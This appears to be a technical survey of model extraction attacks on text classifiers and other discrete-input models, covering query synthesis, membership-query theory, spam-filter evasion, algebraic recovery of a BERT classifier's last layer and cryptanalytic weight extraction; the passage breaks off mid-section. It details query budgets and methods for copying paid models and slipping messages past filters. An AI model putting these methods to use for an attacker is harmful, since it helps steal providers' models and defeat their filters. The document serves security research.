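# Query synthesis for extracting text classifiers and other models with discrete inputs

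## How a model is copied through queries, and what makes an input discrete

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine learning model without being able to look inside it. The attacker sends inputs to this victim model, reads its outputs, and trains a second model, called the surrogate model, on the input-output pairs. The attacker learns about the victim mainly through its outputs, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal. This report is about where those inputs come from when they are discrete, meaning that they consist of separate symbols, such as words in a sentence, items in a shopping history, or categories in a table. Query synthesis means building such inputs from scratch.

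Much of the research on extraction concerns images. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. Some of these attacks involve changing an image by tiny amounts and measuring how the model's output changes. A sentence can't be changed by such small amounts, so text needs separate treatment.

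### Copying a sentiment classifier

Suppose a company charges a small fee per request for a program that reads a film review and returns "positive" or "negative", with a probability. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) simulated this situation. The victim model started as BERT, a publicly released language model trained on a large body of unlabelled text. Krishna and colleagues trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on SST-2, a standard collection of 67,349 sentences with sentiment labels.

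The copying takes three steps. The attacker assembles a list of texts without labels. A script sends each text to the victim and stores the answer. The attacker then takes the public version of BERT, adds an untrained output layer, and trains the whole on the stored pairs until its outputs resemble the victim's. A common measure of the remaining gap is the cross-entropy loss. If the victim gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the surrogate gives it $q_k$, the loss on that text is

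$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k .$$

If the victim returned 0.9 for "positive", a surrogate that puts 0.6 on "positive" has a loss of about 0.55, and one that puts 0.9 there has a loss of about 0.33, the lowest possible for this text. Training adjusts the surrogate's weights to lower the average loss. It doesn't use the correct labels, so if the victim mislabels a sarcastic review as positive, the surrogate trains on "positive".

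Krishna and colleagues sent as many queries as the victim had training sentences, at an estimated cost of $62.35. When the queries were Wikipedia sentences, the surrogate labelled 91.4% of held-out sentences correctly, compared with 93.1% for the victim. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) priced similar attacks on four sentiment and topic classifiers at Google's rates of the time. The costs ranged from $7.10 for 7,098 queries to $520 for 520,000.

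An attacker can also work in rounds. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) sent the victim a random batch from a large public collection and trained a first surrogate on the answers. They then ran that surrogate over the whole collection, used its outputs to pick the next batch for the victim, and repeated the process. The surrogate runs on the attacker's own machine, so running it incurs no fees, and only the batches sent to the victim count against the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send.

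### Why anyone would do it

The obvious reason to copy a model is to save money. The surrogate can be queried for free, and its owner didn't have to collect and label training data. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, add that an attacker may want to evade a model that filters spam, fraud or malware, or to learn about the data it was trained on.

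He and colleagues tested one form of evasion. With full access to their surrogate, they computed which words in a text most influenced its output. They added typos to those words ("egg" became "agg") and sent the altered texts to the victim. For a classifier of news topics, 47.5% of the texts that fooled the surrogate also fooled the victim.

*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a surrogate can help an attacker learn about the victim's training data. It trains a small extra model to predict an author's gender or age group from the surrogate's internal representation of a text. To train this extra model, the attacker needs some texts whose authors' gender or age group is already known. The paper found that the surrogate made such inferences easier, even though the victim had returned only sentiment or topic predictions.

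### What the attacker has to start with

Nearly all extraction studies assume the attacker knows the task and the class names, which any paying customer needs anyway. Their other assumptions about the attacker vary widely, mainly in four ways.

The attacker may or may not know the victim's architecture. He et al. tested all four pairings of two BERT sizes as victim and surrogate, and the surrogate's accuracy on news topics stayed between 89.9% and 91.0%. The typing-error attack was more sensitive to a mismatch. Against a large BERT, its success rate fell from 59.3% with a large surrogate to 42.7% with a smaller one. These mismatches are small, since both models are BERT.

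Some interfaces return probabilities, and others return only a hard label, the name of the predicted class. The difference can be large for simple models. Tramèr and colleagues could solve for the weights of a logistic regression directly from its probabilities, while their label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries for some model types. The difference was small for the SST-2 classifier, where Krishna and colleagues got 91.3% accuracy with hard labels and 91.4% with probabilities. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on limiting extraction from interfaces that return scores, describes fine-tuned classifiers that providers still serve this way.

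The choice of query texts can greatly affect the surrogate's accuracy. One classifier that He and colleagues attacked sorted blog posts by topic with 97.1% accuracy. A surrogate trained on the victim's answers to the victim's own training texts reached 96.8%. Surrogates trained on its answers to the same number of product reviews or news articles reached 88.2% and 83.1%, respectively.

*Query budget.* Fees set a limit on the number of queries, as do rate limits and the risk that the provider notices.

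### Accuracy and agreement

There are two ways to score a surrogate. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly. Agreement, which some papers call fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same label as the victim. For a victim $f$, a surrogate $\hat f$ and a set $D$ of test inputs,

$$\text{Agreement}(f,\hat f,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x)=\hat f(x)\big],$$

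where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. The formula contains no true labels, so an attacker can compute it without having any.

Suppose the victim labels ten reviews and gets the last two wrong. Surrogate A repeats both errors and adds one of its own, while surrogate B makes only one error, on a review that the victim got right.

| Review | True label | Victim | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
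|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 5–7 | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| 8 | positive | positive | negative | negative |
| 9 | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| 10 | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| **Agreement with victim** | | | 90% | 70% |

Surrogate B is the more accurate classifier, but it agrees with the victim less often. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, tie the two scores to the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants a free sentiment classifier wants accuracy and would prefer a model without the victim's mistakes, while one preparing an attack on the victim wants a model that agrees with it even where it is wrong.

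With two classes, the two scores together also show how many errors the models share. The SST-2 victim was wrong on 6.9% of the held-out sentences and the surrogate on 8.6%, and they agreed on 94.9%. Both must therefore have been wrong on the same 5.2% of sentences, which means the surrogate repeated about three quarters of the victim's mistakes. Some of this overlap may come from copying, but some sentences are hard, and two unrelated models would also get many of the same ones wrong.

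Agreement also depends on the test inputs. Krishna and colleagues trained surrogates on Wikipedia sentences and random strings of words, but found lower agreement on these kinds of input than on the victim's own kind of data.

### A pixel can move and a word cannot

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, in a table. *PerturbScore* (2023), a study of how changes to text relate to changes in those numbers, writes the sentence's embeddings as a grid with one row per token. All the later arithmetic runs on this grid and is continuous.

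A pixel in an image can change in brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 and the picture looks the same. Pixels are technically discrete too, since an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels, but these levels are ordered and close together. An attacker who works out the ideal change can therefore round it to the nearest level and lose almost nothing. A vocabulary has no such order, so entry 4,812 might be "dull" and entry 4,813 "Danube". In *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023), which adapts an image technique to text, a change therefore consists of a position in the sentence and a new word to put there. The paper's example turns "I love you" into "I the you".

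The attacker can alter an input's embedding on the surrogate, but the victim's interface accepts text, so the attacker must turn the altered embedding back into words before querying the victim. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that the altered values may not match any word. The attacker can use the nearest word instead, but *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) warns that this word can be far from the altered embedding and change the meaning. Gradient methods, which change an input in small calculated steps, have this problem.

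Trying everything is out of the question as well. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^n$ sequences of length $n$. Assume a vocabulary of 30,000 and a sentence of ten tokens:

$$30{,}000^{10}\approx 5.9\times 10^{44}.$$

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even one good sentence has 299,990 variants that differ from it by a single token. That is more than four times the number of queries that Krishna and colleagues used for their entire attack.

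Inputs other than text can also be discrete. Tramèr and colleagues call a feature categorical if it takes one of a finite set of values, and continuous if it can take any value between two bounds. A customer's occupation and the identity of a film in a viewing history are both categorical. The number of possible inputs is sometimes far smaller than for text. A table with ten columns, each with five categories, allows about 9.8 million different rows.

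### Building queries or choosing them

An attacker can get discrete inputs in two ways. In query synthesis, the attacker makes new ones, whether by drawing words at random or by having a language model write them. In pool selection, the attacker chooses which texts to send from a large existing collection. The terms come from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner selects which examples are to be labelled.

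Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) argue in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that synthesis is the better description of an attacker, who can send any input and needs no realistic data. Invented inputs may make no sense to human labellers, but an automated victim model can still label them. For example, one random query in the SST-2 experiment began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote", and the victim model rated it 76.54% negative.

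Synthesis does not necessarily give a better surrogate than selecting queries from a pool, and attacks in the literature on text use both. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists random words, text derived from Wikipedia and task-relevant selections among the sources that attackers have used. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks on language models that write text. Four drew their queries from a fixed pool, and two built at least part of each query. The distinction is a little blurred, because a sentence taken at random from Wikipedia is not constructed and is hardly selected. It is simplest to count it as pool selection with a very crude rule.

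### Why results from different papers rarely compare

The published percentages can't be compared directly to find the best source of queries, because the attacker's starting conditions differ between papers. In their evaluation study, Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers on image classifiers by the attacker's data (four kinds), the answers the attacker receives (three kinds), and whether the attacker's model has the same architecture as the target, which gives 24 combinations. They hold that a comparison is fair only within one combination. The fullest combination contained at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations contained none.

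Papers within one combination can still differ in what they measured. Many did not report agreement. Some reported the surrogate's accuracy, which means little without the victim's accuracy. Only 18 of the 47 papers stated whether the surrogate began from a pre-trained model, which would give it a large advantage. Query counts can also mislead, because a paper may report its full query budget even if the attack stopped improving long before reaching it.

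Oliynyk and colleagues judged the work outside image classification too scattered for firm conclusions, although they expect their recommendations to apply there too. The text papers do vary in the model outputs they used, their query budgets and their metrics. Pal and colleagues used hard labels, allowed 30,000 queries and reported agreement. Krishna and colleagues mostly used probabilities, made 67,349 queries on SST-2, and reported both agreement and accuracy. He and colleagues reported accuracy and based their query budgets on the size of each victim's training set.

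Results also depend on the victim. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (*Attackers Can Do Better*, 2025) found that earlier papers had drawn contradictory conclusions, then ran 180 attack configurations against each of three image classifiers. Surrogates reproduced the victim's correct labels much more reliably than its wrong ones. An attack on a more accurate victim can therefore show higher agreement without being a better attack.

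Even when attacks are tested under the same conditions, the best one can depend on the measure. Liu and colleagues tested six attacks with the same victim, the same starting surrogate and 1,000 queries each. Model Leeching came within 0.1 percentage points of the best average accuracy but had the lowest similarity to the victim's responses. QEDKS had the highest similarity but came fourth on accuracy. These models generated text, so the ranking may not hold for classifiers. For text classifiers, the comparisons that deserve the most weight are those within a single paper that changed only the source of the queries.

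## What theory proves about learning from chosen discrete inputs

Learning theorists studied the attacker's problem before prediction services existed. They considered a learner that tries to identify an unknown rule by requesting the label of any input it constructs. They call each request a membership query. An attacker queries a victim model in the same way, so theorems about how many membership queries a learner needs also apply to model extraction. Most of these theorems concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. Simple spam filters work this way, and so does the last layer of a typical neural text classifier.

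### Why building an input can beat picking one

If a classifier has a single numerical feature and an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, a learner that labels random points needs about $1/\varepsilon$ of them to place the cut-off within $\varepsilon$, because few points land near it. Binary search needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, since each answer halves the remaining interval. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is ten queries instead of roughly a thousand. The learner can choose these inputs from a large pool instead of building them, because the pool will contain a point close to each midpoint.

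With two features, a learner that constructs its queries can need exponentially fewer than one that selects them from a pool. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare the two on half-planes, rules that label one side of a straight line positive. To bring its error down to $\varepsilon$, the learner that constructs queries needs about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of them, while the one that selects from a pool needs about $1/\varepsilon$ in the worst case.

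Suppose the pool consists of 1,000 points evenly spaced around a circle, and the unknown line cuts off just one of them. Querying any other point returns "negative" and eliminates only that point, so the search can take 999 queries. A learner that can build its own points can query far outside the circle, where the positive side of the line covers almost half of all directions. Three queries in evenly spaced directions are enough to find a positive point. About ten more locate the edge of the positive side by halving the remaining angle each time. The edge shows which way the line faces and therefore which point it cuts off.

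Constructed queries don't help with every rule. Wang and Dughmi give the counterexample of an interval rule, which labels inputs positive only between two unknown values. A very short interval could be anywhere, and a query that misses it reveals almost nothing about where to look next.

For linear classifiers with many features, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves a similar limit on pools. Selecting from a pool does not substantially reduce the number of queries unless the pool is exponentially large, and a pool that large contains nearly any query the learner might construct. A learner that constructs its own queries still needs few of them. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) splits a problem with $d$ features into $d-1$ two-dimensional searches, which take about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$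 queries in total. With 100 features and 15 queries per search, 1,485 queries determine the direction of the weights to within about 0.05, if the weights are scaled to length 1. The method also works if the victim randomly flips some of its answers, but it then needs more queries.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied algorithms of this kind to model extraction. They estimated that extracting most of the linear classifiers they attacked would take 900 queries, which would cost $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. All these methods rely on being able to query any point the algorithm selects.

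### When every feature is yes or no

Suppose a filter represents an e-mail by eight yes/no features, each recording whether a particular word is present. It adds up the weights of the words it finds and blocks the message if the total is 8 or more. The weights are 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 and 1. The attacker knows only that an empty message passes and that a message with all eight words is blocked.

Adding the words one at a time gives a path of nine messages from the first to the second. The label must change somewhere along the path, and binary search finds where in three queries.

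| Query | Words present | Total (hidden from the attacker) | Answer | Where the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 6 | passes | after word 4 |
| 2 | 1–6 | 11 | blocked | at word 5 or 6 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 7 | passes | at word 6 |

The attacker now has two messages that differ only in word 6 and get opposite labels, so word 6 must have a positive weight. The method takes only eight queries for two e-mails that differ in 200 words.

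But a word is either present or absent, so the search stops after the third query, and the attacker hasn't learned how close either message is to the threshold. If the threshold were 10 instead of 8, all nine messages on the path would keep their labels, while a message with words 4, 6 and 8 would go from blocked to passing. If feature 6 could take any value between 0 and 1, the label would change at 0.25, and ten more queries would locate that value to within a thousandth. The attacker would then know that the message with five words falls short of the threshold by a quarter of word 6's weight, and could measure the other weights relative to word 6's.

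The attacker can try other combinations of words, but may need a very large number of them to identify the filter exactly. For example, a filter can block only one particular message by giving weight 1 to each word in that message and weight −1 to every other word, with a threshold equal to the number of words in the message. Any missing or extra word brings the total below the threshold. With a vocabulary of eight words, there are 256 such filters, and each query can test for only one of them. According to *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty, 2014), when weights can be −1, 0 or 1, a learner needs roughly $2^n$ queries for $n$ features. That is about a billion queries for 30 words, so the learner can do little better than try every input.

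Learning takes fewer queries when negative weights are ruled out. If the weights are whole numbers from 0 to $t$, Abasi and colleagues' algorithm needs $n^{O(t)}$ queries, where $O(t)$ means at most a constant multiple of $t$. The best known lower bound is $n^t$. The number of queries is therefore polynomial in $n$ for a fixed $t$, but it can still be large, since $n^t$ is a billion for 1,000 words and weights up to 3.

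*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison between real-valued and yes/no inputs. The paper uses a model of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, in which the learner sees random positive examples, may make membership queries, and must never label a negative input positive. In this model, linear classifiers can be learned with a polynomial number of examples and queries if the inputs are real numbers, but not if the learner can query only combinations of zeros and ones. For each such combination, some linear classifier labels only that one negative, so the learner can't safely call an input positive until it has evidence about that input itself.

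These standards are much stricter than most attackers need. A filter that blocks one message in a billion is nearly impossible to identify exactly, but a surrogate that blocks nothing agrees with it on all the other messages.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender could learn a classifier efficiently from examples, an attacker who needs only a close approximation can learn one efficiently too. The attacker runs the same kind of learning algorithm on inputs labelled by the victim. The attacker's task is easier in one way, because some classifier of the right type is certain to fit the victim's labels perfectly, which may not have been true of the defender's original data. The proof works for discrete inputs and does not require the attacker to construct queries. It assumes that the attacker's inputs come from the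 same distribution as the defender's, which is a strong assumption for an attacker who has no data from the victim's task. It also covers only classes of model with a formal guarantee of efficient learning, which large neural networks generally lack.

Vorobeychik and Li also considered a defender who switches at random between two classifiers. If the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability $p$, the attacker's best copy has an error rate of $\Delta\min(p,1-p)$. For example, if they disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses each half the time, the error rate is 5%. In their tests on spam filters, this protection weakened as the defender trained on more data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

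### Getting one message past a spam filter

A spammer may not need a copy of the filter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who only wants a message that passes the filter and differs as little as possible from the ideal advertisement, because each change makes the advertisement sell less. The attacker starts with one message that gets blocked and one that passes, and may submit any others.

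When features are continuous, their algorithm starts at the blocked input and changes one feature at a time to its value in the passing input until the label flips. This takes at most one query per feature. Binary search on the feature that flipped the label then brings the input very close to the boundary. The algorithm next moves along each other feature, doubling the step until the label changes and then narrowing down the exact point. This line search, which was impossible in the eight-word example, gives every weight relative to the first. The minimum-cost disguise changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Lowd and Meek prove that, for any chosen $\varepsilon$, the algorithm finds a disguise whose cost is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, using a polynomial number of queries.

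That method fails for yes/no features. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses a filter with whole-number weights, plus one extra feature whose weight is between 0 and 1. The extra feature matters only if some set of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a set is known to be hard.

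Their algorithm for yes/no features therefore works without learning the weights. It starts from the message that passes and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal advertisement. It undoes any change that the message doesn't need in order to pass, then looks for two changes that it can replace with a single new one. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. If some passing message had fewer than half as many, its most useful change would help more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, and the algorithm would have found a replacement. The guarantee is weaker than for continuous features, and it holds only if every change counts equally.

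Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 yes/no features. The simulated spammer knew only a list of English words. The results below come from 1,000 runs for each filter and word list.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
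|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
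| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No disguise used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, compared with the guaranteed limit of 2 times. The figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a first word that flipped the label, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expect a real spammer could usually get around this by starting from a different pair of messages.

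With the dictionary list, disguising a single advertisement typically took more queries than the 67,349 that Krishna and colleagues used to copy a whole sentiment classifier. The comparison is rough, because the sentiment attack produced only an approximate copy and started from a pre-trained model. Lowd and Meek also designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse, and say that domain knowledge can cut the number of queries considerably.

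Their filters also ignore word order, so adding or removing a given word changes the total by the same amount in any message, which isn't true of a language model like BERT. Related searches exist for other models, such as one by Tramèr and colleagues that traces the paths of a decision tree. A membership query can also be a newly written sentence.

### Solving for the last layer of a text classifier

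Many text classifiers consist of a public encoder, such as BERT, which turns a text into an embedding, followed by a small private linear layer. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) exploits this structure. If the victim's owner froze the encoder and trained only the last layer, the attacker can download the same encoder and compute the embedding of any text locally, so only the last layer remains unknown.

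For a text with embedding $y$, the last layer gives class $k$ the score $a_k\cdot y+b_k$, where $a_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ is a constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. With two classes, the sum cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from the other:

$$\log p_2-\log p_1=(a_2-a_1)\cdot y+(b_2-b_1).$$

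The attacker knows $y$ and gets the left-hand side from the victim's answer. If the victim returns 0.9 for class 2 and 0.1 for class 1, the left-hand side is $\log 9\approx 2.20$. Each query gives one linear equation in the unknown differences. BERT-base has 768-dimensional embeddings, so there are 768 unknown weight differences and one unknown constant. In theory, 769 suitable texts are enough to solve for them all.

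With three classes there are twice as many unknowns as with two, but each answer gives two equations instead of one, so the minimum is still 769 queries. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the attacker never learns the individual $a_k$ and $b_k$, and the surrogate's predictions don't depend on them.

This avoids the problem of discrete inputs because the attacker needs to know the embeddings but not choose them. Any texts work if their embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove that random embeddings are almost certainly linearly independent, and they confirmed in experiments that real texts work too. They used extra queries and a least-squares fit to limit rounding errors.

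On the SST-2 sentiment task, 769 queries gave a surrogate that agreed with a frozen BERT-base victim on 100% of test sentences. On MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, about twice as many queries also gave 100% agreement. But the frozen victims were poor classifiers, with 75% accuracy on SST-2 and 43% on MNLI, compared with 91% and 83% for victims whose encoder was also fine-tuned.

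Fine-tuning changes the victim's embeddings, so the attacker's no longer match them exactly and the equations hold only approximately. Agreement with the fine-tuned victims fell to 83% on SST-2 (1,821 queries) and 44% on MNLI (3,456 queries). Agreement was lower when the owner had fine-tuned the encoder more strongly.

The choice of texts then mattered too. With 1,536 queries against the fine-tuned SST-2 victim, unused sentences from the same dataset gave 81% agreement and random strings gave 63%. This fits a wider criticism in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), which attributes most of the apparent success of extraction attacks to data the attacker already has. The paper cites the attack's roughly 2,000 queries among results that look much better than active learning usually achieves.

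Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried a hybrid attack. They first trained a surrogate on the victim's answers, which brought its encoder closer to the victim's. Then they used that encoder's embeddings and the same answers to solve for the last layer. When the number of queries was 10% of the size of the victim's training data, the hybrid agreed with the victim at least as often as a surrogate made by ordinary training in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, with gains of up to 4 percentage points. With only one or two thousand queries, it did worse in most cases.

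On SST-2, ordinary training alone, with 1,536 Wikipedia sentences, reached 91.6% agreement with a fine-tuned BERT-base victim. The purely algebraic test used a different victim, but the result suggests that the equations alone are of little use once the encoder has changed.

The attack also needs precise probabilities. If a service rounds them to two decimals, a reported 0.90 could be anything from 0.895 to 0.905, so the left-hand side of the equation could be anything from 2.14 to 2.25. A hard label reveals only the sign of the left-hand side. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected rounding and added noise to work as defences but did not test them.

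### Why recovering all the weights takes real-valued inputs

A separate line of work uses ideas from code-breaking to try to recover every weight in a network. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, attack networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off.

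These bends reveal the weights. Suppose that the network has one hidden layer, and that at input $x$ exactly one unit is on the point of switching. Let $w_i$ be that unit's weight on input feature $i$, and let $c$ be the weight that the output layer gives the unit. Moving feature $i$ by a small amount $\delta$ in each direction gives

$$f(x+\delta e_i)+f(x-\delta e_i)-2f(x)=c\,\delta\,|w_i|,$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $e_i$ means a change in feature $i$ only. The contributions of all the other units cancel, because their outputs change in a straight line. Repeating the measurement for each feature gives the relative sizes of the unit's weights, and further measurements settle their signs. In deeper networks, the attacker recovers the first layer, accounts for its effect and moves on to the next. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted an image classifier with about 100,000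 weights in roughly three million queries. The copy's output never differed from the victim's by more than about one part in 30 million.

The formula shows why the method needs real-valued inputs. The attacker must first find an input at which a unit is about to switch, and then move $\delta$ away from it without making any other unit switch. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore assume that the attacker can submit any real-valued input. With yes/no features, the smallest step is 1, which may switch many units at once, and there may be no valid input at the switching point. Text is harder still, because replacing a word changes hundreds of embedding values together.

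*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists five reasons why these attacks don't carry over to commercial language models, starting with token inputs. The others are activation functions other than ReLU, components such as attention and normalisation, model size, and outputs of limited precision. The paper's attack recovers only the last layer. Like the grey-box attack, it works with random texts, but it doesn't need a public encoder. It collects the model's scores for every token in the vocabulary and exploits the fact that they all come from a much shorter list of hidden values. Without the encoder, the attacker can recover the layer only up to an unknown linear transformation.

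Later work has removed some of the other obstacles. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted small trained image classifiers from hard labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies matched the originals' labels on over 98% of test inputs, though these were random numbers rather than images. The attacker could again submit any real-valued input.

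Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a complete transformer block, the component that language models stack many times, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026). Their largest block had just over a million parameters, and the attack needed fewer than half as many queries as parameters. The attack handled attention, normalisation and a modern alternative to ReLU. It also worked when the block computed with 16-bit numbers, with the copy's relative error below 1%. The blocks were synthetic and far smaller than a commercial model, but the work deals with three of the five obstacles that Carlini and colleagues had listed.

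The attacker in this setting submits arbitrary vectors (lists of real numbers) instead of tokens, up to a size limit, and receives the block's output for the last one. Some queries consist of several copies of one vector followed by vectors of zeros. Others come in pairs, a sequence and its exact negative, and the attacker moves both along a continuous path. A vocabulary has no word whose vector is the exact negative of the one for "dull", and no series of words that leads smoothly from "dull" to "Danube". An attacker limited to typing text therefore could not send these queries, although an interface that accepted embeddings directly would remove that particular barrier. The block also has no positional encoding, which many language models use to represent where each token is in the text.

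## Why methods built for images fail on text

Attacks on image classifiers usually build their queries with gradients. A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as each number in the input increases. Krishna and colleagues wrote that the usual searches for informative inputs do not transfer to text because text is discrete. Their statement covers several separate problems, some much easier to get around than others.

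### Stepping along the surrogate's gradient

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced a method called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The attacker starts with a small set of images $S_0$, collects the victim's labels for them and trains a first surrogate. For each image $x$, the attacker then takes the class $f(x)$ that the victim assigned and computes the gradient of the surrogate's output for that class, $\hat f_{f(x)}(x)$. The method uses only the signs of this gradient. Every pixel moves by the same amount $\lambda$, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative:

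$$S_{t+1}=S_t\cup\big\{x+\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \hat f_{f(x)}(x)\big):x\in S_t\big\}.$$

The victim labels the new images, the attacker retrains the surrogate, and the cycle repeats. The reasoning is that the surrogate needs more labelled examples in the directions in which its output changes most.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier they had trained through the online service MetaMind. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and ran six rounds with $\lambda=0.1$, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1. Each round doubled the collection, which brought it to 6,400 images. The surrogate then labelled 67.0% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the victim. A surrogate that started from 150 images of the standard test set reached 81.2%. Their main goal, however, was to make altered images that would fool the victim, and up to 84.24%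 of those images did.

The method copies models poorly even on images. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) tested it on four image classifiers, and the surrogates reached 13% to 69% of the victims' accuracy. On photographed house numbers, the surrogate's accuracy was 17.2%, while one trained on pure noise images reached 77.7%. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the poor results to queries that stay too similar to the attacker's starting images. They started with only 100 images and stopped after six rounds because further rounds no longer helped.

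Papernot and colleagues used only hard labels from the victim and computed the gradient on the surrogate, whose weights the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that the victim doesn't even need to have a gradient, so the method also works against decision trees. An attacker can therefore compute the same step for a text classifier, but turning the result back into text is difficult.

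### Rounding a shifted embedding back to a word

Rounding a pixel to the nearest allowed value changes a step of 0.1 by at most 2%. In a text classifier, the step moves a word's embedding, and rounding the result to the nearest word can change the step far more.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words with two-dimensional embeddings: "dull" at (1.0, 1.0), "slow" at (0.6, 0.8), "lively" at (1.2, 2.4) and "Danube" at (2.2, 1.8). The attacker has a review containing "dull" and wants a variant with a higher "positive" score from the surrogate. At "dull", the gradient of this score is (0.2, 0.9). Both components are positive, so the attacker adds $\lambda$ to each coordinate.

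| Step $\lambda$ | New position | Distance to "dull" | Distance to "slow" | Distance to "lively" | Distance to "Danube" | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 1.30 | dull |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.76 | dull |
| 1.0 | (2.0, 2.0) | 1.41 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.28 | Danube |

Any step below 0.52 returns the original review, which gives the attacker nothing new to send, and any larger step produces a review about a Danube film. No step size produces "lively", the word the attacker was looking for.

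Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, tested a version of this step designed for text. It picks the replacement word whose displacement from the original best matches the signs of the gradient. Of the six methods they compared, it is the only one whose success rate they rate as low. They were trying to fool classifiers, not copy them. This version also changed words at random positions, which may partly explain the poor result.

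### A generator that searches for disagreement

Another family of image attacks is data-free, meaning that the attacker has no real examples from the victim's task. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The generator's training rewards images on which victim and surrogate disagree, while the surrogate's training reduces that disagreement:

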